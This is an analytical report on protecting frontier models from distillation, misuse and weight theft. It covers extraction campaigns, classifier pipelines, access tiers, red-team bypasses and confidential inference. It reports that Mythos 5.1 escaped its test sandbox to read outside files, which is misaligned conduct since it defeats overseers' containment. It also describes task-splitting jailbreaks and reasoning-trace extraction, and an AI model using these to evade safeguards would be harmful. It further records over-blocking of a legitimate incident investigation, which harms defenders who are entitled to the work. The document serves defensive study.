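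Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits of distillation as very uneven. A company without a good training process for one skill can gain a lot from a little data from the leading model. But the article describes most distillation as fairly routine use of a model to process and refine existing data, which a developer could do with many different APIs.

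### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the details of the February accusations against three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | Evidence for who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers for China | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
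| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure; timing matched public product plans |

DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning as well. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

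Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers with large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. But its post didn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't replied to requests for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the companies' gains were "meaningful"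 and "substantial", although Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely.

OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. Google's example, according to Lawfare, involved 100,000 queries to Gemini.

In a June letter, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts in just over six weeks, according to ThreatCluster's summary in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). By September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two periods overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added together. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

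According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's September report accused seven Chinese companies in all, including Xiaomi and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had started passing their own customers' live conversations to Claude and training on its replies. This is much harder to spot than a flood of similar prompts because the questions come from real people. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information, and those customers may not have known that it was going to another company.

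In a US government memo in April, Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. According to ASIS International, the White House planned to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate, and was exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Lawfare's commentators doubted the plan would frighten any Chinese developer.

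In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and claimed that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government likely knew about it. This is a much stronger claim than Anthropic's figures support. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens, but a large model trains on trillions. A small amount of good data can matter a great deal late in training, but the advisory doesn't measure how much the extracted data mattered.

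Parts of the advisory are also hard to follow. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3 came out. The agencies may mean later versions, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes, so Moonshot could have run it without using OpenAI's API.

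China publicly rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the accusations to hold back Chinese development, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article also raises the charge of hypocrisy, since American companies have trained on pirated books and scraped web pages, and the American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for one of its own models. Lichtenberg (2026) placed Anthropic's February accusations in a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

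The accusations combine a complaint about fraud with a complaint about distillation itself. Running tens of thousands of fake accounts to get around a ban is deceptive, whatever one thinks of distillation. It is harder to say whether a company should be free to train on answers it has openly paid for, and the scale of the fraud doesn't settle that question.

### Hiding the reasoning

A provider can hide its model's reasoning from customers or show them only a summary. This removes the most valuable material for a distiller, but honest customers lose a way to find out where an answer went wrong or, for example, why a coding agent deleted the wrong file.

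Hiding a model's reasoning is also difficult. A distiller can ask the model to explain an answer it has already given, as DeepSeek allegedly did, and a provider can't refuse all such requests without also refusing students who want to see the working. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from many models, including private details from real sessions that people had published online.

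Better protection may still be possible. Anthropic said in October 2026 that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company also said that the false positive rate was below 0.1% and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

If the figures are right, distillers face a serious setback. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and the figures are about reasoning, so a company could still train on ordinary answers. Even after a 90% cut, the exchanges attributed to Alibaba would number 15 million, nearly as many as in all three February campaigns combined.

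The effect on honest users depends on whether the 0.1% refers to messages or accounts. If it refers to messages, a service that handles 500 million a day would wrongly block up to 500,000 of them. If it refers to accounts, the safeguards might affect far fewer people, but each might lose access altogether.

### Quotas and linked accounts

RAND uses the term "oracle protection" for defences against people who learn about a model by questioning it. In cryptography, an oracle is a system that answers questions without showing how it works, much like a closed model behind an API. Such protection includes limiting what each answer reveals and how many answers a customer can get.

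A quota on each account works well against a thief with one account, but badly against one who spreads requests across thousands. The campaign described in Anthropic's letter to the senators averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer could easily send in a morning. A quota low enough to stop the campaign would have made Claude almost useless for work.

Quotas force a distiller to open more accounts. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. With a daily limit of 100 exchanges per account, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts for the same output. How much this deters a distiller depends on the price of a new account, so quotas work best with identity checks, which raise that price.

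Looking for connections between accounts is more promising. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst isn't suspicious, but Anthropic could see a pattern when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions whose usage is worth far more than their price. They also recommend that providers share information with cloud companies and resellers, since distillers spread their requests over several services to avoid detection.

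For honest users, the main drawback is reduced privacy. Carlini and colleagues noted that catching a thief who uses many accounts requires pooling all users' queries. Sharing data between companies reduces privacy further, although they can limit this by exchanging technical indicators, such as network addresses, instead of conversations. Honest customers may also look suspicious if they run large batches of similar prompts or unknowingly buy access from a reseller that also serves distillers.

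According to Tom's Hardware, distillers have bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. The provider can't detect this kind of copying because it sees only ordinary customers using the model.

### Altered answers, watermarks and contracts

The advisory also recommends that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A distiller who is banned knows to open another account, but one who receives slightly worse answers could waste weeks training on them. The agencies acknowledge that the distilling companies already test the quality of the responses they collect to detect such countermeasures.

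This defence could be the most harmful to honest users. They may put a subtly worse answer into a program or a medical report without knowing it was altered, whereas a user whose account is wrongly blocked knows about it and can complain. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that don't degrade the experience of legitimate customers, but it would be difficult to design an alteration that affects the student's training without affecting the reader. Altered answers would also fail the seed-based check for stolen weights, unless the provider logged the alteration and repeated it during verification.

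A watermark in the text is less disruptive to honest users. The provider slightly favours certain tokens in a secret pattern that readers won't notice but that can be detected in a large sample. The watermark that Brown and colleagues tested was in the weights instead. If a competitor published or sold watermarked training data, the provider could show where it came from. But a distiller can have another model rephrase the answers, which may remove the pattern, and the watermark can be found only after the data has been taken. The main drawback for honest users is that others might be able to tell which of their texts a model wrote.

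Contract terms cost the provider very little. The February campaigns violated Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions, which gave it clear grounds to close the accounts. A contract is much less useful for recovering the data or punishing a foreign company that signed up under false names. Regional restrictions also exclude every honest business in China along with the distillers.

### A proposed protocol for releasing sensitive outputs

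Some customers need more than text. An outside auditor might need full sets of logits, and a safety researcher might need activations. In *Beyond Attestation*, Das (2026) proposes a way to give them a limited amount of such data without relying on an ordinary quota. The document is an Internet-Draft, the form in which people submit ideas to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Das, who describes himself as an independent inventor, submitted it as an individual. The task force has not adopted it as a standard, and the draft expires in March 2027.

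Suppose a provider allows an auditor 100 sets of logits. Under Das's design, a request would go roughly as follows:

1. The model computes the logits inside a protected area. They can't leave yet, and Das calls them a "candidate release".
2. A validator checks who asked for them, what kind of data they are, where they would go and how many the auditor has already received.
3. A protected counter moves from 99 to 100, which uses up the last of the allowance.
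4. A final checkpoint at the edge of the protected area confirms the permission and lets this one set of logits out.

The next request fails. With an ordinary quota, an attacker might get around this by restoring an old copy of the server from when the counter stood at 20. Das therefore wants a counter that cannot be turned back, for example one maintained by special hardware. He also wants the same permission to be required at every exit, including debugging tools, storage devices and the links between chips. Otherwise an attacker could bypass the check.

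This would improve on attestation, in which hardware signs a statement proving which code is running on a machine. Attestation shows a customer or provider that the machine is in the expected state when a session starts, but not whether a particular piece of data should leave it an hour later. A provider could also build the permission system in ordinary software, though Das says the provider shouldn't then claim the protection that hardware gives.

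The draft describes an architecture but doesn't specify a message format or a chip, so a provider would have to work out most of the engineering. Most honest users would lose nothing, because the design leaves normal answers unchanged. For the same reason, it would have done little about the 2026 campaigns. Das says explicitly that anyone allowed to collect a model's ordinary answers can still train on them.

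## Controlling who may use a model and for what

A customer with no interest in copying a model might still use its answers to break into a hospital's computers. Refusing every question about computer security would also block the hospital's own staff, who ask many of the same questions. The provider therefore has to give different people different permissions, which it can enforce only while the model stays on machines it controls.

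*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave an early account of this approach, which some developers had already begun to practise. It described AI software as both information that a developer can share and a tool that people can use without being given the model. The developer has to restrict what people do with the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane thought this was easiest with a cloud service.

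A provider can also build a narrow product around a model that few people may use directly. Claude Security, for example, scans a company's code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the product runs on that model and is available to every customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan, although only vetted users can access the model directly.

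### One request through a protected API

Suppose an engineer at a hospital wants to know whether attackers could exploit a flaw in its booking system. She asks a model, through its API, to write a program that tests for this. On a well-protected service, her request would go roughly as follows:

1. Her software sends the request with an API key, a secret string that identifies the hospital's account. The server rejects unknown and cancelled keys, but it can't tell whether a thief is using a valid one.
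2. The server looks up the account's permissions, which depend on earlier checks of the hospital's identity and its reasons for wanting access. The checks keep out people who won't say who they are. They can't predict whether an approved employee will later misuse the account.
3. An input classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful requests, reads her prompt. It can stop an openly malicious request before the main model starts work. But an attacker might send exactly the same words as she does.
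4. The main model reads the prompt and may refuse because of its training. It can pick up dangers that the classifier missed, but it can't check a claim such as "I work for the hospital".
5. An output classifier reads the answer. It can stop dangerous text that came from an innocent-looking question. It doesn't know what she will do with the answer or what she has already got from elsewhere.
6. The provider logs the prompt, the answer and the account. This blocks nothing, but the next step depends on it.
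7. Software and staff look for patterns across many requests. They can find a harmful task that somebody spread over several days or accounts, and suspend those responsible. By then the user has the answers.

The fourth step is a weak place to check identity. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. The model's refusals also depend on where people use it. In tests without classifiers, it responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful requests sent through the API and 99.5% of those sent through Anthropic's chat service, which adds written safety instructions to each conversation. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failed answers discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. Still, a company that builds a product on the API has to rely more on the other steps.

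Real systems don't always divide the work this neatly. Anthropic's first check for cybersecurity is a probe that checks the main model's activations for signs that a conversation concerns the subject. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything it flags to a separate language model. The outputs of the probe and the language model together determine whether to block the conversation. If the probe flagged 2% of a million requests (an invented figure), the slower language model would have to process only 20,000.

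A block need not leave the user with nothing. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the request instead.

### Permission tiers in 2026

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the level the company calls "critical" for cybersecurity. Such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

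By November, OpenAI had a programme called Daybreak with two levels above ordinary access:

| Access | Who can get it | GPT-6 Sol, a less restricted model | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None |
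| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with further approval |

Individual applicants for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval, and neither does a contract with OpenAI. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test. The extra permissions are off by default, so staff at an approved company don't all get them automatically.

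The gap between the levels can be large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. These figures measure how often a model did what the user asked, not how often its answer worked.

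OpenAI's announcement says Blue removes the system-level filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the later help page says most safeguards still apply. If the announcement is right, nearly all the refusals in this test came from the model's training, and removing the filters made almost no difference. OpenAI trained a separate model for this work, so it has another set of weights to protect.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, the public version, has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. A thief who copied Fable's weights would therefore also have Mythos, without any classifiers.

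The restricted version can do much more. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in an old version of Firefox, though the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers blocked Fable 5.1 so consistently that it performed almost the same as Opus 4.8, the model that takes over blocked requests.

Anthropic has widened access to its Mythos models in stages. In June, working with the US government, it gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. It released Mythos 5.1 in September only to certain American organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). In October it added Mythos 5.1 to its *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three levels of access and is open to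 applicants on any paid plan.

Providers decide what to block partly by judging who benefits. IT Brief describes four classes in Anthropic's policy: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. "Dual use" means that attackers and defenders want the same help. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the form programmers write, because defenders usually have it. It won't look for flaws in compiled programs, the form computers run, because Anthropic considers that practice more common among attackers. However, some defenders also have only the compiled program.

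### How well the classifiers stop misuse

Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score on Anthropic's own test of harmful cyber requests. Attacks by outsiders are better evidence, because a classifier's developer usually knows what the test examples look like. Anthropic hired several outside groups to attack the classifiers.

The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no method that worked across all tasks and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions the testers got useful material by splitting a forbidden task into requests that looked harmless on their own. In four of those sessions, they got a working exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the most dangerous parts.

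Another company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. A third company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to try 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions.

This is fairly strong evidence that casual misuse of Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks is hard. It is weaker evidence about a patient criminal group or a state, which could spend far more than 74 hours and wouldn't report what it found. Better classifiers also can't fully stop an attacker who divides a task into separate requests, because each request may be one that the provider wants to allow. The later review of many requests might reveal the pattern, unless the attacker spreads the requests across companies that don't share information.

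The number of successful bypasses doesn't show how dangerous they are. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to judge severity. The criteria are how much a method adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Trajectory Labs methods score low on breadth because each was specific to one task, and low on ease because each took a lot of manual work.

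### Who gets blocked by mistake

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. When Hugging Face tried to reverse-engineer the attack with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, the models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attempted exploit and blocked it. Hugging Face's investigators used open-weight models instead, as CBS News reported.

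The block came too late to stop the attack, and it deprived the victim, Hugging Face, of some of the best available tools. A real attacker could have switched to open-weight models just as easily. A verification programme might have helped, but only if Hugging Face had applied before it needed one.

False refusals are hard to avoid because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 requests in a million are malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It blocks 99 malicious requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about ten in every eleven blocked requests are harmless. The provider can reduce false refusals by making the classifier less sensitive, but it may then miss more attacks.

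When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the requests that triggered them would be harmless. That average includes people who never ask about security or biology, so a security specialist would presumably trigger the safeguards much more often. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models, and OpenAI acknowledged that its filters could block legitimate defensive work.

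Anthropic says Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5. The company kept a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable. The blocking comes from the classifiers rather than the main model, which refused none of the benign requests when Anthropic tested it through the API without them.

### Privacy and exclusion

Some business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers, so it can't review their requests later. Anthropic therefore requires data retention for its Cyber Verification Program, and told customers with zero retention that they could set up a separate workspace where Anthropic keeps records.

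That may be hard for the customers who need the programme, because a defender's prompts can include passwords, network plans and unfixed flaws. If the provider stores these prompts, someone who breaks into its systems could learn how to attack its customers.

OpenAI treats zero retention as a separate arrangement from Daybreak and allows customers to combine the two in at least some cases. Customers who use zero retention with GPT-6 Cyber have to set up Private Safety Processing, whose name suggests that it runs safety checks without keeping ordinary records. Encrypted processing of user data could further reduce the conflict between privacy and safety checks, but a person would still need to see some information to judge whether a suspicious request was legitimate.

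Identity checks also exclude some legitimate users. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no employer to vouch for him, and some people don't have documents that the provider accepts. OpenAI doesn't let individuals apply for Daybreak Red, however skilled they are. It also warns that approved users who lose all their security keys and recovery keys may never get their accounts back.

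Funding for open-source projects can partly make up for this. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic promised $35 million in credits to organisations that work on the security of open-source software. A volunteer could then benefit from a larger organisation's access without having their own. But the provider still decides which organisations to trust, and a rejected applicant may find it hard to prove the decision wrong.

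### Stolen keys, resellers and contractors

A permission is only as secure as the account that holds it. An attacker who steals a vetted defender's login gets the same model with the same reduced safeguards. Requiring a physical security key at login makes this much harder, because a password alone is no longer enough, but it doesn't protect API keys, which programmers sometimes leave in their code.

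OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list. A thief who copies a customer's API key can't use it from his own computer, but he could still use it from inside the customer's network, where his requests would look much like the customer's own.

Suppliers can lose credentials too. In August 2025, attackers stole digital tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases. They used the tokens to take large amounts of data, which they searched for more passwords and keys. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites this as an example of how outsiders' credentials can put a company at risk.

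When a customer resells access, the provider sees one large account and may not know who is using it, which also helps people who distil models through fraudulent accounts. OpenAI bans its Daybreak customers from reselling access or building it into products for outsiders. It can enforce this only if it notices a violation, for example when one company's account starts sending requests about many unrelated networks.

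A similar problem arises when people use a model through a cloud company or other partner, but it has a better solution. OpenAI offers some Daybreak models through Amazon's cloud, and many people use Claude through Microsoft's cloud or through coding tools. Anthropic asks these Claude users to link their cloud account to its verification portal or, on some other platforms, to enrol there through a link from the platform. Anthropic can then check the user itself instead of relying on the partner's word, but it still depends on the partner to report correctly which account sent each request.

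Contractors may have access that ordinary customers don't, which is reportedly how the unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview. In an earlier and less serious case, a contractor left open a folder with instructions for fine-tuning Anthropic's AI. The press report on that case found no evidence of malicious use. Hurel and colleagues date the report to July 2024, but the article they cite is from July 2025.

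### What outside evaluators need

Independent evaluators have good reason to ask for more access than any customer gets. They test whether a model can help build weapons, whether it deceives people and whether its safeguards hold. If they test the public version, they may learn about the safeguards but not the underlying model. Anthropic had the same problem in its own cyber tests, so it used Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off.

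A model's answers also show only how it behaves on the prompts an evaluator thought to try, and they can mislead her about why it behaves that way. Hurel and colleagues use a scale with three levels of access. At the first, evaluators ask questions and read the answers. At the second, they may also get token probabilities, fine-tune the model and see more about how the developer trained it. At the third, they get the weights, activations and training data, along with the developer's internal findings. Each level allows a more thorough evaluation than the one before, but also makes a theft more damaging.

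To work out the risks, Hurel and colleagues held three workshops and consulted 39 experts in all, with support from Google. They rated how much each kind of access could contribute to each kind of harm. "High" means the harm would be much more difficult without that access. Some of their ratings are:

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Tampering with the model | Access after the job ends |
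|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and see outputs | Medium | High | Not applicable | Medium |
| Read weights and activations | High | Medium | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Change weights or safety controls | Medium | High | High | High |
| Reach the inference hardware | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

These ratings are expert opinions, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. One looks wrong. They mark read access to the weights after an evaluator's contract ends as not applicable, but an evaluator who still had that access would obviously be a risk.

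Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a little fine-tuning would remove a model's refusal to help with cyberattacks. Under the paper's proposals, the developer would first vet her staff and check her organisation's security. She would log in with a hardware key and fine-tune the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which she couldn't export the weights. The developer would log her sessions, and her login would expire automatically at the end. Her contract would require her to destroy the data and to report any dangerous ability within a fixed number of hours.

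The contract would also protect the evaluator. When she tries to defeat safeguards, she behaves much like an attacker, and without an agreement the developer might ban or sue her. Hurel and colleagues suggest a legal safe harbour for good-faith research. They are less clear about how she can stay independent when the developer chooses her, sets her access and reviews her questions. A developer who knows what she is testing could also prepare the model for it.

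The paper excludes the risk that the model itself misbehaves, but a sandbox also has to contain the model. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

Hurel and colleagues don't define how much access is enough, and recommend that developers, evaluators and governments first agree on common terms. Evaluators may also need information that no level of API access provides. When the evaluation organisation METR assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, it ran its own tests, interviewed an Anthropic researcher and used a further source that it said it couldn't disclose. The extra information probably improved METR's judgement, but outsiders can't check what came from the undisclosed source.

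## Running a model without exposing its weights to the operator

Accounts and permissions limit what customers and evaluators can do with a model, but they don't restrict whoever runs the machines. A developer can encrypt its weights on disk and on the network, but ordinary inference requires decrypting them, because the processor has to compute with the actual numbers. While the model runs, the decrypted weights sit in memory, where they can be read by anyone who controls the machine, such as an administrator at a cloud company or an intruder who has taken over the operating system.

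Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), it isn't yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. Their design uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) instead. The processor still decrypts the weights, but only inside an area that the operating system can't read.

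The model owner has the weights, the customer has the prompts, and the service provider, usually a cloud company, has the machines. Each treats the other two as possible attackers. The design also assumes that an attacker may control everything on the server outside the TEE.

### From an encrypted file to an encrypted reply

The owner first encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. The decryption key goes to a key broker, a service that holds keys and decides which programs may have them. A server then goes through these steps:

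| Step | What happens | Who has to trust whom |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The machine starts only system software with a valid signature | The owner trusts whoever signs that software |
| Measurement | The hardware records a fingerprint of each program it loads | The owner trusts the hardware's maker to record honestly |
| Attestation | The hardware signs a statement with the fingerprints and a new public key from the program in the TEE | The owner trusts that nobody has stolen the signing key |
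| Check | The broker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list | The owner trusts whoever runs the broker or can edit the list |
| Key release | The broker encrypts the weights' key so that only that program can read it | The owner trusts the approved program, but not the network in between |
| Decryption | The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and runs the model | The owner trusts the program and the hardware's isolation |
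| Encrypted reply | The program encrypts the answer for the customer | The customer trusts the program and the hardware, and can check the attestation first |

Each fingerprint is a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the software. The hardware can chain the hashes together:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next program)

Changing any program or the programs' startup order changes the final record. The owner can work out the correct record in advance and have the broker reject any other.

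The new public key in the statement ensures that only one running program can read the broker's answer. An eavesdropper could copy the statement and send it to the broker, but he couldn't decrypt the reply, because only the program in the TEE has the matching private key.

The owner therefore doesn't have to trust the cloud company's administrators, network or storage, but it does have to trust the hardware, which the cloud company sometimes makes. Amazon, for example, supplies both the machines and the technology that isolates them, Nitro. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders can't easily verify such a company's controls, though a third party has reviewed Amazon's.

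### Who controls the key and the program

The most convenient place for the broker is the owner's account with the same cloud company. But an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account there can find the encrypted weights, edit the broker's policy to give himself access, and decrypt them. The TEE does not prevent this, even when it works perfectly.

The owner could run the broker on its own machine instead. This removes the risk of someone editing a policy in the cloud, but the owner then has to build a secure key system and verify attestations correctly, both of which are hard. A third option is to run the broker inside the TEE, so the key never leaves it. RAND's SL4 benchmark effectively requires this, because it calls for the TEE to generate the key and be the only place that stores it. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the broker would have to run continuously and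 hold the key in encrypted memory.

Keeping the key inside the TEE also isn't enough if the owner trained the model outside one, since an unencrypted copy already exists. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner either destroy that copy as soon as the encrypted version is ready, or train the model inside a TEE too, in which case even the owner's staff never have direct access to the weights. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the broker offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

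The approved program handles the decrypted weights, so a bug or backdoor in it could leak them even though every signature is valid. Publishing the source code lets all three parties inspect it. They also need to know that the compiled program matches the source, because whoever compiles it could add something. With a reproducible build, each party can compile the source and get the same file, so if something was added to the approved program, it won't match their copy.

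If the owner leaves a program on the approved list after discovering a flaw in it, an attacker can start the old version, let it collect the key and then exploit the flaw. Even inside a TEE, a compromised program could hide weights in its replies, so inference verification is still needed.

### Protecting prompts and protecting weights

A service can protect the weights, the customer's data or both. A hospital that runs an open-weight model in the cloud doesn't need to hide the weights, but it doesn't want the cloud company to read its patients' records. A developer that installs a closed model in a customer's own data centre needs to protect the weights from the customer, who already has the prompts and could try to copy the model.

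If only the weights must stay secret, the customer can send a prompt over an ordinary encrypted connection, and the cloud company can decrypt it and pass it to the trusted execution environment (TEE). If the prompt must stay secret too, the customer's software has to check the TEE's attestation and encrypt the prompt so that only the program in the TEE can read it.

This second arrangement makes it harder to control misuse. A provider that can't read prompts can't look for harmful requests in its logs, so the classifiers would have to run inside the TEE and report only what the provider needs to know. This puts more code next to the weights, and the customer has to inspect that code, or trust someone who has, to be sure it doesn't report everything.

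Neither arrangement does anything about distillation, since the customer still gets the model's answers.

### Getting the weights to the AI chip

TEEs began on central processors (CPUs), but large models run on accelerators, which are separate chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). The protection has to cover the accelerator and the connection to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe four ways to do this:

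| Arrangement | How the weights reach the accelerator | What the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| TEE on the accelerator only | Encrypted all the way; the CPU just passes them on | The accelerator |
| TEEs on both chips | The CPU's TEE decrypts them and encrypts them again for the accelerator | Both chips |
| CPU's TEE has exclusive access | Unencrypted, over a connection that other programs can't use | The CPU, the access controls and the accelerator's other protections |
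| Whole virtual machine is the TEE | Unencrypted, from one part of the protected machine to another | The same, plus a complete operating system |

The unencrypted options can work with accelerators that lack a trusted execution environment (TEE), but they are vulnerable to some side-channel attacks. The accelerator still needs a way to isolate its memory and turn off debugging.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the TEE on an Nvidia GPU can't operate without a second TEE on the CPU. The CPU's TEE is a protected virtual machine, which is a rented computer simulated in software that the cloud company's own software can't read. Intel's technology for this is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

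On Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, the protection also encrypts the commands the CPU sends to each GPU and the traffic between GPUs. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

It is less clear whether the weights stay encrypted inside the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say they stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what the system encrypts doesn't include that memory. Thiergart and colleagues call for tamper protection around accelerator memory because data there is unencrypted during computation. Encryption therefore may not stop someone who can probe the chip itself.

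### How much speed it costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on the same machine, with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs, first with protection on and then with it off. The slowdown depended far more on the software than on the chips:

| Work on B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, a model with 229 billion weights | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, the same model | About 3% |
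| One GPU, standard software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Standard software runs much slower with protection on, mainly because it has to wait while each newly generated token is copied from the GPU to the CPU. Without protection, it does other work during the copy. When Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate worker, nearly all of the slowdown on a single GPU disappeared.

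Encrypting the commands adds a separate delay of about 12 microseconds per command. In a test that imitated one step of text generation, the CPU sent 181 separate commands, and the step took 6.4 milliseconds instead of 2.6. When the researchers recorded all the commands once and replayed them as a single unit, the protected version was 4% slower. The extra 12 microseconds per command explains at most 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds that the protection added, so something else must also have slowed the separate commands.

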